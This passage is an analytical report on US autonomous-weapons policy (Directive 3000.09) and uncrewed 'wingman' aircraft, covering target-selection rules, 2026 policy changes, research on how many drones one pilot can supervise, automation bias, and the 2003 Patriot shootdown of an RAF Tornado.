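A wingman might also switch targets. The pilot names one aircraft, and on the way the software finds another that is closer or easier to hit. If the pilot had selected both as part of one group, the switch is allowed, since a semi-autonomous weapon may rank the targets an operator has chosen. Otherwise, the software has selected the target itself, which makes the wingman an autonomous weapon unless the switch was a malfunction rather than something engineers designed it to do. Both cases would look the same from outside, so an investigator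 would need the design documents to tell them apart.

If the wingman proposes the second target and waits until the pilot accepts it, the pilot has selected that target. If the wingman instead sends a message such as "switching in five seconds unless cancelled", a pilot who is busy dodging a missile and never reads it has not selected anything. Such a wingman is at best operator-supervised, and five seconds may be too short to count as supervision.

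In the last of the five cases, the missile itself locks on to the wrong aircraft. An AIM-120 can fly towards its target on data from the launching aircraft, then switch on a small radar in its nose and home on what that radar finds. If an airliner is close to the target then, the radar may lock on to the airliner instead. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that maximise the chance that only selected targets are in the "acquisition basket", the region the radar covers when it switches on. The missile therefore remains semi-autonomous even if it hits the airliner, and the hit is another unintended engagement.

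That classification depends on a pilot or software applying the tactics. A pilot who sees an airliner behind the target can delay the shot. If the wingman times its own shots, its software needs a rule to do the same, and that rule works only if the wingman has detected the airliner.

The decision to attack may also be made away from the aircraft that fires. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed wingman that finds and labels targets for an armed one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should extend to any software that selects targets and directs weapons, wherever it runs. This is persuasive for target selection, because moving the choice from software on a wingman to software in a command centre does not return it to a person. But the paper also proposes that the directive cover any military software agent whose actions can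 lead to a kill. That could include a program that only plans refuelling, and would blur the directive's current distinction between choosing a target and helping someone else choose it.

### What the directive requires

All weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not specify the level. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that says the right level can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It adds that human judgment does not require manual control, and can consist of a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive's requirement is looser than meaningful human control, a proposed standard that would require a person to have enough knowledge,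 time and power to control an attack.

A ten-minute permission might therefore satisfy the directive over an empty ocean but not beside an airline route. Some flexibility makes sense because the two situations differ so much, but a supervising pilot cannot tell from the directive alone whether a particular order leaves enough judgment to humans.

British policy is flexible in a similar way. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A pilout who sets an area, a time limit and a type of target might meet the British requirement without watching the attack. The wingman in that example is an autonomous weapon under the American definitions,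 but British policy depends less on that category than on whether there was enough human involvement for the circumstances.

The American requirements for displays and controls are more concrete. Both must be easy for trained operators to understand. A display might, for example, indicate which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. It must give "transparent feedback on system status", and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A wingman that reports only "on task" while it turns to attack would be hard to reconcile with the feedback requirement. However, the directive sets no limits on delay or workload, so a display that a pilot understands at a desk might pass even if the pilot could not use it in a dogfight.

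Testing has to be realistic, with opponents who adapt and try to defeat the weapon. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The directive expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal, since a weapon that never fired would meet that goal. After the first operational tests, further changes must be suitably tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.

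That requirement complicates the overnight software updates that Shield AI expects the Air Force to use. The directive encourages fast changes by requiring officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. But an update that introduces a new operating state may need extra tests, and one that takes the weapon substantially outside what officials approved needs a new review. An engineer who adjusts how far a wingman chases an intruder would need to know whether the change calls for extra tests or a new review.

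Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, the provision for human judgment, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results and the legal review.

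Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only equipment
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

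They still have to pass the normal approval process, and the directive's other requirements apply to them.

The 2012 directive did not contain the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. The exemption probably covers an operator-supervised wingman that switches targets to shoot down a missile coming at it, but it does not cover one that switches because another aircraft is an easier kill. Shooting at the enemy fighter that launched the missile is harder to classify, because a fighter is equipment but has a person in it, and the current directive takes its definition of "materiel", its word for equipment, from another document.

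A wingman forty miles ahead of its pilot might also count as defending the pilot's aircraft, since the exemption for crewed platforms includes defence by other, networked weapons. The directive requires the defence to be "local" but gives no distance. If the Air Force wanted its wingmen to search for and attack targets freely under area permissions, the word "local" would be a weak argument for avoiding senior review. If it fields them with only semi-autonomous modes, they don't need that review.

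The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow such a waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception but requires legal reviews in a separate part that the waiver does not cover. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and conduct its reviews openly, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

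Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, which is behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten posts as of February. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets, and three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. But the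 directive requires monitoring for changes that could lead to unintended engagements, so even a few such answers are a concern.

### New doctrine and an overdue revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter about the future describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

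The chapter describes what the armed forces expect to do in the future. It does not approve a particular weapon or replace the reviews in Directive 3000.09. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though according to Bloomberg it does not supply them. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine correctly predicts that practice will change.

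On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews afterwards. As of 4 December 2026, the 2023 directive was still the latest publicly available version.

The revision may exist without being public, as the targeting doctrine did for about two months. A secret revision would be a change of practice, because the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release. Congress should find out either way, because the Congressional Research Service lists a law that requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. Other laws require notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, a yearly report on the approval and deployment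 of lethal autonomous weapons.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has moved quickly to create a new command for its autonomous forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin work on drones and other uncrewed systems across the armed forces. She lists deadlines for naming a commander and consulting Congress, but none for the directive. The Pentagon may therefore decide who will run these forces before it publishes new rules for their weapons.

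The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says these proposals followed a dispute in which the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

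The Senate bill uses the directive's phrase about human judgment without defining it, so a pilot could not tell from it whether a ten-minute area permission is acceptable. But it would prevent the defence secretary from deleting the requirement, which is possible while it appears only in a directive. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the next revision, but that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

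Another clause in the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority over operational testing. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that only the Senate had proposed it. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the new command in the final defence bill looked doubtful. The human-judgment clause is separate, but it too would need the agreement of both houses.

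## How many wingmen one pilot can supervise

A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if someone can watch it and stop it in time. A pilot directing four wingmen may not have time to watch any of them closely, and Directive 3000.09 sets no limit on that workload. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can supervise without performance falling below a set standard.

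How many wingmen one pilot can supervise depends heavily on the standard of supervision required. A pilot might keep eight wingmen inside their patrol areas and still fail to notice one turning to attack an airliner.

### The formula for fan-out

Researchers first worked out fan-out for ground robots, using neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below the standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and sending the order.

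Suppose each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 90. It goes through a cycle of 110 seconds and occupies the person for 20 of them. Dividing 110 by 20 gives 5.5, so the person has time for five vehicles. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The added 1 is the vehicle the person is dealing with while the others work alone.

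This estimate assumes that the person turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the person deals with another one, or it may wait because the person has not noticed that anything is wrong. The corrected formula is:

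fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from real wingmen.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out | Whole vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol, no waiting | 90 s | 20 s | 0 s | 90 ÷ 20 + 1 = 5.5 | 5 |
| Quiet patrol, some waiting | 90 s | 20 s | 10 s | 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Combat | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s | 30 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

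Combat shortens neglect time because orders go out of date faster. A pilot could therefore supervise four wingmen on the way to a fight but only two once it starts. If an air force based the team size on what the pilot can supervise during the flight out, the pilot would be overloaded in combat, when a mistaken attack is most likely.

Waiting time is awkward to use in predictions because queues grow longer as vehicles are added, so a waiting time measured with four drones may be too short for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not as a forecast of the actual number.

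### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the pilot's own aircraft. It assumes that a person spends all their time on the vehicles, but a fighter pilot also has to fly, search for enemies, talk on the radio and stay alive. If those jobs take half the pilot's time, the fan-out in each row of the table halves, leaving two wingmen on patrol and one in combat. Even these estimates are on the high side, because the pilot cannot choose when to attend to the wingmen. A missile warning comes first, and the wingmen have to wait, however urgent their requests are.

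Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the quiet patrol without waiting, five vehicles would keep a person busy for 100 of every 110 seconds, or 91 per cent of the time. Four would take 73 per cent and three 55 per cent, so a person could supervise at most three and stay under the threshold. These figures do not include the work of flying the fighter.

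Averages also don't show how long wingmen wait when several need help at once. If one enemy attack forces a decision about each of four wingmen, and each decision takes 20 seconds, the last wingman waits a minute before the pilot turns to it. In that minute, two aircraft flying head-on, each at 500 knots, get about 31 kilometres closer. Requests are likely to bunch like this in combat because one event often affects the whole formation.

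The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent, but wingmen may depend on one another. If one searches with its radar and another carries the missiles, moving the first would leave the second without target data. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder, mainly because of interactions between the aircraft. The paper describes the growth in complexity as exponential. The number of pairs of aircraft grows more slowly than that, but still rises from 3 among three aircraft to 15 among six.

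### Tests with operators on the ground

Cummings and Mitchell applied their formula to an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

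The researchers divided the operators into four groups of three and gave each group different software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, adding waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent for the most automated version and by up to 67 per cent for the others. Cuts of that size would lower a paper estimate of eight wingmen to about five at best and fewer than three at worst.

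Problems that operators had not noticed, such as a drone circling because its operator had forgotten to fire, caused 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Software advice sometimes made matters worse. One version pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

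The waiting times in seconds do not carry over to a cockpit, because each group had only three people, which the paper acknowledges is very few, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The cause of the waiting probably still applies. A pilot who is also flying has less time to look for problems than these operators had, although modern mission autonomy may produce fewer problems.

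In an earlier experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. With 16, they did significantly worse on three objective measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

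The limit of somewhere above 12 missiles may be too high for wingmen, because the operators mainly had to decide where each missile should go. A pilot supervising wingmen may also have to give them new tasks, manage their fuel over a patrol area and protect them. The operators sat at a desk with two screens, so the result is better evidence about someone in a command centre than about a fighter pilot.

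The number of aircraft one person can supervise can vary severalfold with the kind of supervision, even for experts. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) worked with experienced military drone operators and found that one operator could monitor the health (engines, communications and so on) of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and cameras of only about three.

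The display also affects how many aircraft one person can supervise. Five operators first compared 13 readings for each of five drones against a paper checklist. They took about five minutes per drone and said they could not imagine adding a sixth. When the researchers put all the drones' readings on screen together and marked abnormal values, the time fell to two minutes and stayed there when the number of drones doubled to ten. A better cockpit display could therefore let a pilot supervise more wingmen without any change to the wingmen themselves.

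The mission task is closer to a supervising pilot's job, which includes judging what each wingman is doing as well as whether its engine works. But the three-drone result came from people in a simulated ground control room. A pilot who must also fly should expect to supervise fewer than three wingmen at that level of detail, unless they need much less help than those drones did.

### How one person can supervise 100 drones

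The strongest evidence for much larger numbers comes from parcel delivery. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on a simulation of its operations around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the busiest condition, the target was for each pilot to be responsible for 80 to 100 drones in flight. During an hour-long trial, crewed aircraft came near the drones and the weather turned bad.

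The researchers estimated workload from sensor readings such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements. They found that overall workload was not significantly different with 80 to 100 drones than with about 25 to 30, and that the pilots' awareness of the situation was good or very good. The report says these results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding drones harms a pilot's performance.

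That claim is too broad. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events themselves, so a pilot can leave them unattended for a long time (a long "neglect time"). In bad weather, the pilots were expected to pause all the drones with a single decision. Adding drones to such a system adds little work. Eye-tracking data from the busiest condition came from only six pilots, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. Every pilot also did the busiest condition in the second session, when practice might have offset some of the extra load.

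Pausing everything is a safe response for a delivery company, but a fighter pilot whose wingmen are under attack does not have that option. The Wing pilots also did not have to select targets or fly an aircraft of their own. The study still gives good reason to think that the number of aircraft alone is a poor measure of workload. Eight wingmen on a routine flight home might demand less attention than two that each need permission to fire.

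In field trials that ended in 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had one commander direct more than 100 small ground and air robots through mock urban missions. The commander chose tactics for groups of robots, such as surrounding a building, and software divided up the work. The trials are stronger evidence than a simulation that one person can direct many real machines. But the commander was on the ground and had more time to correct a mistake than a pilot would have with jets closing at 1,000 knots.

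### Fighter pilots in the Munich simulator

The tests closest to real cockpit conditions come from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university, where German Air Force pilots have flown a fast-jet simulator while directing uncrewed aircraft. The university's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019) describes a four-week campaign with two pilots each week. *Completion of OpFoKus at the Air Force*, also from the university, describes scenarios ranging from weakly defended to contested airspace.

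The pilots give task orders, which the researchers call task-based guidance. Brand and Schulte (2021) applied the same broad approach to helicopter crews. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) used the simulated fighter jet to test software that turns a pilot's task into a plan for several uncrewed aircraft. The pilot can give the task to one aircraft, or give it to a whole team and let the software divide it.

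Giving tasks to teams was faster and left less room for error, although pilots sometimes needed to go down a level and direct a single aircraft. The pilots trusted the system highly and could imagine using a similar one in future. Schwerd and Schulte describe a similar pattern in the Munich simulator, where pilots chose high automation when time was short and used lower-level control to improve the software's plans. This suggests that pilots check the details least in the most urgent moments, when a wrong target would also be hardest to catch.

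More automation did not always help. In an earlier Munich design, up to five uncrewed aircraft divided a complex task by negotiating among themselves. Heilemann and colleagues report that pilots became complacent and that their awareness and control suffered. The later design puts the planning in one place, beside the pilot, partly so that the pilot can see and change the plan.

Dudek's (2025) dissertation on directing drones from a fighter cockpit, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, reports four more simulator studies with German Air Force pilots. One compared having the software propose a task for the pilot to accept with having it wait for the pilot's own order and criticise that. The results suggested that criticism can help pilots notice the software's errors but makes each interaction take longer.

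In the fan-out formula, longer interactions reduce the number of wingmen a pilot can supervise. If checking an order for errors raised interaction time from 20 to 30 seconds in the quiet patrol with no waiting, fan-out would fall from 5.5 to 4. An air force might reasonably accept the lower fan-out for an attack order and choose the quicker method for a patrol.

These studies transfer better than the desk experiments because the pilots were qualified and had a jet to fly. But they mainly compared ways of giving orders and did not test how many aircraft a pilot could handle at most. Heilemann and colleagues describe applications with three to five uncrewed aircraft and one command aircraft. Three to five is therefore a workable number for simulator trials, but this does not show that a pilot could supervise five in a real battle, under sustained g-forces and at risk of being killed, neither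 of which a ground simulator reproduces.

Real air combat may also leave less time than a formula based on averages suggests. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* says that the tactical situation can change within seconds and predicts "vast" time pressure on a pilot who must also correct several drones' plans. It adds that faster decision aids will increase the pressure. They shorten each interaction, but if both sides have them, the pilot also has to respond to an enemy who decides faster.

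### Ratios of 3:1 to 8:1

*Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that proposals for American fighters have ranged from three to eight wingmen per crewed aircraft. It is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Because the ratios are per aircraft, eight wingmen for a fighter with two crew members could mean four per person. The ratios also don't specify what the wingmen will do. Supervising eight that stay in formation and fire only at targets the pilot has picked is a different task from supervising eight that search separate areas.

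Suppose again that the pilot has half of each minute for the wingmen, that each interaction takes 20 seconds, and that no wingman ever has to wait. By this rough calculation, with three wingmen, each must be able to work alone for 100 seconds at a time. With eight, each must manage five minutes, in which it flies about 77 kilometres at 500 knots. That is plausible on a quiet patrol, but in a fight the software would have to make most of the decisions during those five minutes.

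Planners can therefore reasonably assume that one pilot can supervise three wingmen when directing each separately, though combat might reduce that to one or two. The experiments offer little support for supervising eight this way. Eight is more plausible if the pilot gives orders to groups, but the pilot would then know less about what each aircraft was doing.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force office that buys the wingmen, has said that the workload problem is unsolved. On 1 December 2026, he told a simulation and training conference that military operators in general already faced "a massive cognitive load". Turning to uncrewed aircraft, he warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick reports that Air Force officials have made broadly similar points before and that the Navy and Marine Corps face the same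 questions.

Cropsey's warning is an experienced official's judgement, and he gave no measurements or safe ratio. It still deserves weight because his office has an interest in the programme's success. He wants decisions about what to shoot to be "largely intuitive" and compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. But a phone is simple because its designers decided what to hide. If a cockpit designer hid the software's uncertainty about a track, the pilot's decision would be easier but more likely to be wrong.

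He also wants pilots to make decisions faster. Shorter interactions would increase fan-out, but they might leave a pilot too little time to realise that a supposedly hostile aircraft was following an airliner route.

### Ways to supervise more wingmen

**Orders to groups.** A pilot can give four wingmen one order instead of four separate ones. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants could group drones into teams and direct each team without managing every aircraft. The Munich pilots also assigned tasks faster to teams than to single aircraft. Tests with fighter pilots support this remedy more directly than the others here.

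Commanding a swarm as a single unit works less well when the pilot needs to correct one aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues cite research by Coppin and Legras in which a swarm performed much worse when people intervened directly in its algorithms. Heilemann's Munich group therefore proposes giving the pilot a single software representative for the swarm. This protects coordination, but a pilot who sees one member approaching the wrong aircraft may have to stop the whole swarm.

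Software can coordinate far more aircraft than a person can check. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the software, reports coordinating teams of 200 aircraft in simulation. That figure does not measure a pilot's ability to notice one wrong target among 200 attacks.

With **alerts by exception**, the wingman would contact the pilot only when it needs a decision or is about to do something the pilot may want to stop. This saves the pilot's attention while everything goes well. But the most automated software that Cummings and Mitchell tested worked partly this way, and its drones still had to wait when operators failed to notice problems. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which operators did better when the software needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they objected.

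An alert also depends on the wingman's software detecting that something is unusual. If the software classifies an airliner as a bomber with high confidence, it may not send an alert. Alerts are more reliable for conditions the software can measure, such as low fuel or a failed link. For attacks, requiring the pilot's consent is safer than letting the wingman proceed unless the pilot objects. However, consent takes more time, and the pilot may still give it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

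Software could monitor a pilot for signs of overload and take over some tasks. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that uses eye movements to predict when an operator is about to have more work than time. In an experiment, alerts based on the model halved the rate of drone damage. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) combines physiological signs with records of what the operator is doing, which should help because a fast heartbeat alone could have many causes.

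The Munich group has built such aids for aircrews. The helicopter assistant that Brand and Schulte tested estimates the crew's present and future workload and changes how much it does for them. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System in Manned Unmanned Teaming*, Heilemann and Schulte tested three levels of help with German Air Force pilots, in which the software could give a hint, simplify the task or take it over. The group has reported lower workload and better performance from its helicopter trials, which is encouraging, but a helicopter is slower and usually has a crew of two.

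Letting software take over a pilot's task is riskier when the task is part of an attack. The software would take over when the pilot was most overloaded and least able to check its work. If it began selecting targets because a sensor had detected stress, a wingman could change from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Designers could avoid this by letting the software take over navigation, fuel planning and formation flying, but never target selection.

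A simpler solution is to have a second crew member manage the drones. Outside analysts believe the person in the back of China's two-seat J-20 will do this. In July 2024 Major Joshua Campbell, of a US Air Force institute that studies Chinese air power, recommended that his own service evaluate the idea. He saw it as a possible model for the F-15EX, an American two-seat fighter, until more advanced AI is available.

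Research on teams partly supports this. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator controlling the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating. Wingmen around one fighter may well share an area, so two people who each controlled half of them might get in each other's way. Giving all the wingmen to the back-seater avoids most of that problem, though the pilot still has to know where they are and what they are about to attack.

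A second crew member does not guarantee a manageable workload. *Managing Cockpit Crew Excess Task Load in Military Manned-Unmanned Teaming Missions* (Maiwald, Rauschert and colleagues, 2011) described extreme demands on helicopter crews who flew a mission while managing several drones. A second seat also takes up space, adds weight and puts another life at risk. Pilots of the single-seat F-22 and F-35 would have to get human help from outside the aircraft, perhaps from an operator on an E-7, and could lose contact with that person during a fight.

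## Trust, over-reliance and lost awareness

A pilot with only two or three wingmen, a number within the fan-out estimates for quiet conditions, may have time to check each request to attack but may not use it. A pilot who believes a wingman is nearly always right has little reason to check further, and one who no longer trusts it may ignore a correct warning.

### Trusting a wingman the right amount

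A conference briefing from NDIA (2022), an American defence industry association, gives a common definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a job to a machine or acting on its output. A pilot dodging a missile might rely on a wingman without trusting it, by approving a doubtful request because there is no time to check.

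Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a machine matches its reliability at the task. Suppose a wingman is good at identifying aircraft over open sea but bad at it near a busy coast. A pilot with calibrated trust approves its requests quickly over the sea and checks them carefully near the coast.

Over-reliance means depending on a machine more than its reliability justifies. This pilot would be over-relying on the wingman by approving requests near the coast just as quickly, and might kill the passengers of an airliner as a result. Under-reliance means depending on a machine less than its reliability justifies. After one false alarm, for example, a pilot might ignore all the wingman's warnings and be killed by an enemy fighter that the wingman had correctly reported approaching from behind.

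Automation bias, a common cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily and to miss what the machine does not report. A biased pilot might approve an attack the wingman recommends even though the fighter's own display shows the target climbing steadily along an airline route. The same pilot might overlook an enemy on that display because the wingman has not reported one. Even an unbiased pilot who weighs all the available evidence properly may rely too much on the wingman if the manufacturer has overstated its reliability and the pilot has no other source to consult.

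A pilot loses situation awareness when they no longer know what is happening or about to happen. This can occur even if the pilot's trust in the wingman is well calibrated. For example, a pilot who spends forty seconds evading a missile may look back at the screen and not know which of two aircraft the wingman is following.

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one operating mode but it is in another. A pilot might tell a wingman to intercept an aircraft and expect it to request approval before firing, unaware that an earlier permission to attack anything hostile in the area is still active. This pilot needs to know what the wingman will do next, and better information about its reliability would not help.

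### When most requests are correct

Even software that is right about almost every track can be wrong in many of its requests to attack. The figures below are hypothetical. The software examines 1,000 tracks, 50 of them hostile. It flags 98 per cent of the hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the others, and asks permission to attack each track it flags.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
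| Tracks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Requests to attack | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| No request | 1 | 931 | 932 |

The software classifies 980 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy. Yet 19 of its 68 requests to attack, or 28 per cent, are against aircraft that are not hostile. This happens because the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, is low. Harmless aircraft outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false requests.

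A pilot is likely to see more correct requests than false ones, and may see several correct ones in a row. If the requests arrive in random order, the first five will all be correct for about 18 per cent of pilots. These pilots have good reason to feel confident, but the chance that their sixth request is false is 19 in 63, or 30 per cent. Because the target was beyond visual range, pilots may also never learn that they approved a false request, and would then remember it as a success.

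Training can give pilots a misleading impression of the same software. In an exercise where half of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, only 10 of 500 requests would be false, and a pilot could reasonably conclude that the wingman's requests are 98 per cent reliable. But near an airline route where only five of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, about 20 of the 25 requests would be false.

Independent evidence can remove most of the false requests. Suppose a second source confirms 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft but also wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the others. A pilot who attacks only when both sources identify an aircraft as hostile would attack about 47 hostile aircraft and two harmless ones. The share of mistaken attacks would fall from 28 per cent to about 4 per cent, but the pilot would fail to attack two or three more hostile aircraft.

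Checking a second source helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. A second wingman with the same radar and software might misread the same airliner for the same reason, and a pilot who looks again at the first wingman's track gains nothing. Better evidence could come from a camera, a flight plan or an E-7 crew that saw where the aircraft took off. A correct reply from an electronic identification transponder is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders sometimes fail.

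### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system, which combines a radar, computers and missile launchers, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Much like a pilot who receives a wingman's request, the crews had very little time to judge whether the software had correctly labelled a distant object.

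Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly for them. The system queried the object electronically and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

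The software worked as programmed when it identified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on types from around the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria detect more missiles, but they also produce more false alarms when most objects in the sky are friendly aircraft.

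The lack of a reply had causes on both sides. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not query the aircraft with the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. The board thought a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

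The crew had learned, in the Ministry of Defence's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The missile warning put them under pressure to act at once. If they had waited, the software would probably have revealed the error by reclassifying the Tornado as its flight path changed.

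The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of routes past Patriot batteries. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, since the other seven factors could have endangered any aircraft with a broken transponder. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, recommended checking every aircraft's transponder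 after take-off and modifying the Tornado to warn its crew of any failure.

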